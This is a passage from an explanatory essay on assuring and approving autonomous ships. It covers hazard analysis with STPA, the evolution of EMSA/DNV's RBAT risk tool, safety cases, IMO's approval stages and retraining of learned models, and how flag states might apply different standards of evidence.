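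The shortcut has two weaknesses. A real emergency may also damage the fallback, as when a power failure stops both the engine and the thrusters. The drills start when the ship enters the fallback, so they leave out hazards that its monitors don't detect. If the monitors miss half of the emergencies, even a perfect fallback helps only with the other half.

The owner should also record how often each state occurs in service, how long it lasts and how it ends. If the designers expected two fallbacks a year and the ship has 20, their risk assessment is wrong even if nobody has been hurt.

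### Analysing hazards without failure rates

Tests cover the hazards that somebody thought of, so the list of hazards is important. IMO's references include System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards. Analysts first name the losses to prevent, then draw who or what controls each process. For every command, they ask whether harm could follow if it is missing, given when it is unsafe, given at the wrong moment or in the wrong order, or applied for too long or too short a time. Finally, they look for possible causes of each harmful case.

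System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) suits learned models because it can identify hazards that arise without a component breaking. For an autonomous boat, "keep course" is an unsafe command near a diver, and one possible reason for issuing it is that the camera model has mistaken the diver's flag for a marker buoy. The analysts can then require a second check whenever the model reports a marker buoy. STPA doesn't give the probability of such an error, and it covers only the hazards that the analysts think of.

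EMSA, which commissioned the earlier studies of fallback states, also had DNV develop a Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) for autonomous ships. EMSA's *Framework for Generic Risk Assessment Tool for MASS Concepts* (2020) began with a conventional formula:

$$\text{risk} = \text{failure frequency} \times \text{probability that recovery fails} \times \text{severity}$$

DNV dropped it within months because, as EMSA's *Specific MASS Concepts & Risk Evaluation Technique Proposed for Testing the RBAT* (2021) explains, many failures would come from software, whose failure probabilities are inherently hard to predict. The new version combined the severity of the worst outcome with the effectiveness of the measures against it.

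DNV's experts then tried the tool on three invented fleets, according to EMSA's *Testing of RBAT on Specific Cases of MASS Concepts* (2022). They found that two scenarios could get the same rating even if one hazard was much more common than the other. The current version therefore also takes exposure to the hazard into account. *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2024) explains this version step by step. Adding exposure seems a sensible compromise, because people can count how often a ship meets kayaks even if they can't predict how often its software will misjudge one.

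A less deadly accident can pose a greater risk. A collision with a ship could kill more people than one with a kayak, but Kvinnesland and colleagues point out that the risk remaining after protective measures may be higher for the kayak. A kayak may not appear on radar, so fewer of those measures work.

RBAT has strict rules about what counts as protection:

- A system can't count as its own supervisor. Fault detection inside it earns only moderate credit, because one software flaw may disable both the function and the check.
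- A second measure has to work on the assumption that the first did nothing.
- Several measures that rely on a person count separately only if the person has a separate way to detect the problem for each.

Under these rules, the ship approaching the diver flag has little protection. No system raises an alarm, so the only safeguard is a person noticing the flag on the camera image. The tool gives credit for this only once per scenario, and only if somebody is watching continuously rather than waiting for an alarm.

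The final decision on each measure is less strict. Analysts answer yes or no, and they may answer yes when they feel confident that the measure meets the criteria, so two careful teams could disagree.

A *safety case* is a written argument, based on such evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The main claim might be that a ferry avoids collisions on one route. Narrower claims about detection, planning and braking support it, each with its own tests, proofs or analyses. *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design* (Glomsrud, 2024) builds a safety case from contracts between the ferry's parts and considers how simulation can provide evidence that a part meets its contract. After updating a part, engineers can trace which claims relied on the old version. A safety case can still be persuasive and wrong, so somebody outside the project should look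 for gaps.

### How a ship gets approved

IMO sets out five stages of approval, which may overlap: a preliminary design, approval of that design, testing, final approval and operation. The company agrees the criteria with the flag state, and the basic standard is the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship".

Chapter 7 of the Code calls for mitigation layers that are mainly independent of one another and include the fallback states. The number of layers should be proportional to the risk, and tests should verify that they work. The Code doesn't define independence, but RBAT offers a usable way to check it. Analysts look for hardware or software that two layers share, and for outside events that could disable both, such as a fire, a lightning strike or radio jamming.

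Under Chapter 10, testing and assurance of the software should continue throughout its life. The Code is less clear about when a retrained model needs a new official check. An additional survey should follow a major modification, which may include an update that could affect a software system's "compatibility, security and stability". But retraining a camera model could make it miss more swimmers without affecting any of these.

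Two other provisions partly close this gap. The company should re-evaluate its concept of operations, the document that describes how the ship works, whenever software changes, and repeat the affected part of the risk assessment if the document changes. But a new model that does the same job in the same waters may leave the document unchanged. It would be safer for a flag state to treat any change in a safety-related model's parameters as a modification and require the changed model to pass a fixed set of tests before the ship uses it.

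### Who decides how much proof is enough

The Code is *goal-based*, meaning it sets out what a ship must achieve and leaves the method open. IMO also intends it to be neutral between technologies and to avoid accidental barriers to new ones. There is a good case for this. The search methods and verification tools described above have changed so much since 2022 that a binding list of tests from that year would already be out of date. A canal ferry and an ocean-going tanker also need different evidence.

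A goal without a standard of proof can mean different things in different countries. Before the Code existed, EMSA warned that each flag state might interpret the approval process for alternative designs in its own way, which would create different levels of safety. The warning still applies, because the Code builds on IMO's guidelines for that process and lets a flag state accept a different process.

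For rare accidents, nobody can measure in time whether a ship meets the standard "expected of a conventional ship". It would take decades of operating the ten ships to show that they match a low accident rate, and the flag state has to decide before they enter service. IMO defines validation as testing "to prove" that a ship is safe in real operations, but none of these methods can prove that, so in practice approval will depend on somebody's judgement of incomplete evidence.

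Human oversight makes that judgement harder. In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026), the legal scholar Friedman argues that the draft Code's definition of autonomy contradicts its requirement for human oversight. One flag state might therefore accept a weak detector because an operator is watching, while another might ask for proof that operators catch its mistakes.

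The Code has one safeguard against owners switching to a lenient flag state. A ship's certificate lapses when the ship changes flag, and the new state should issue another only when it is fully satisfied. An owner can still choose a lenient state at the start.

A common minimum standard of evidence would be better than a fixed list of technologies. Flag states could publish the criteria they agree on with each company, the number and variety of test encounters, the measured success rate of each fallback state, and the changes that require new tests. IMO could compare these during its experience-building phase, before it writes the mandatory Code.
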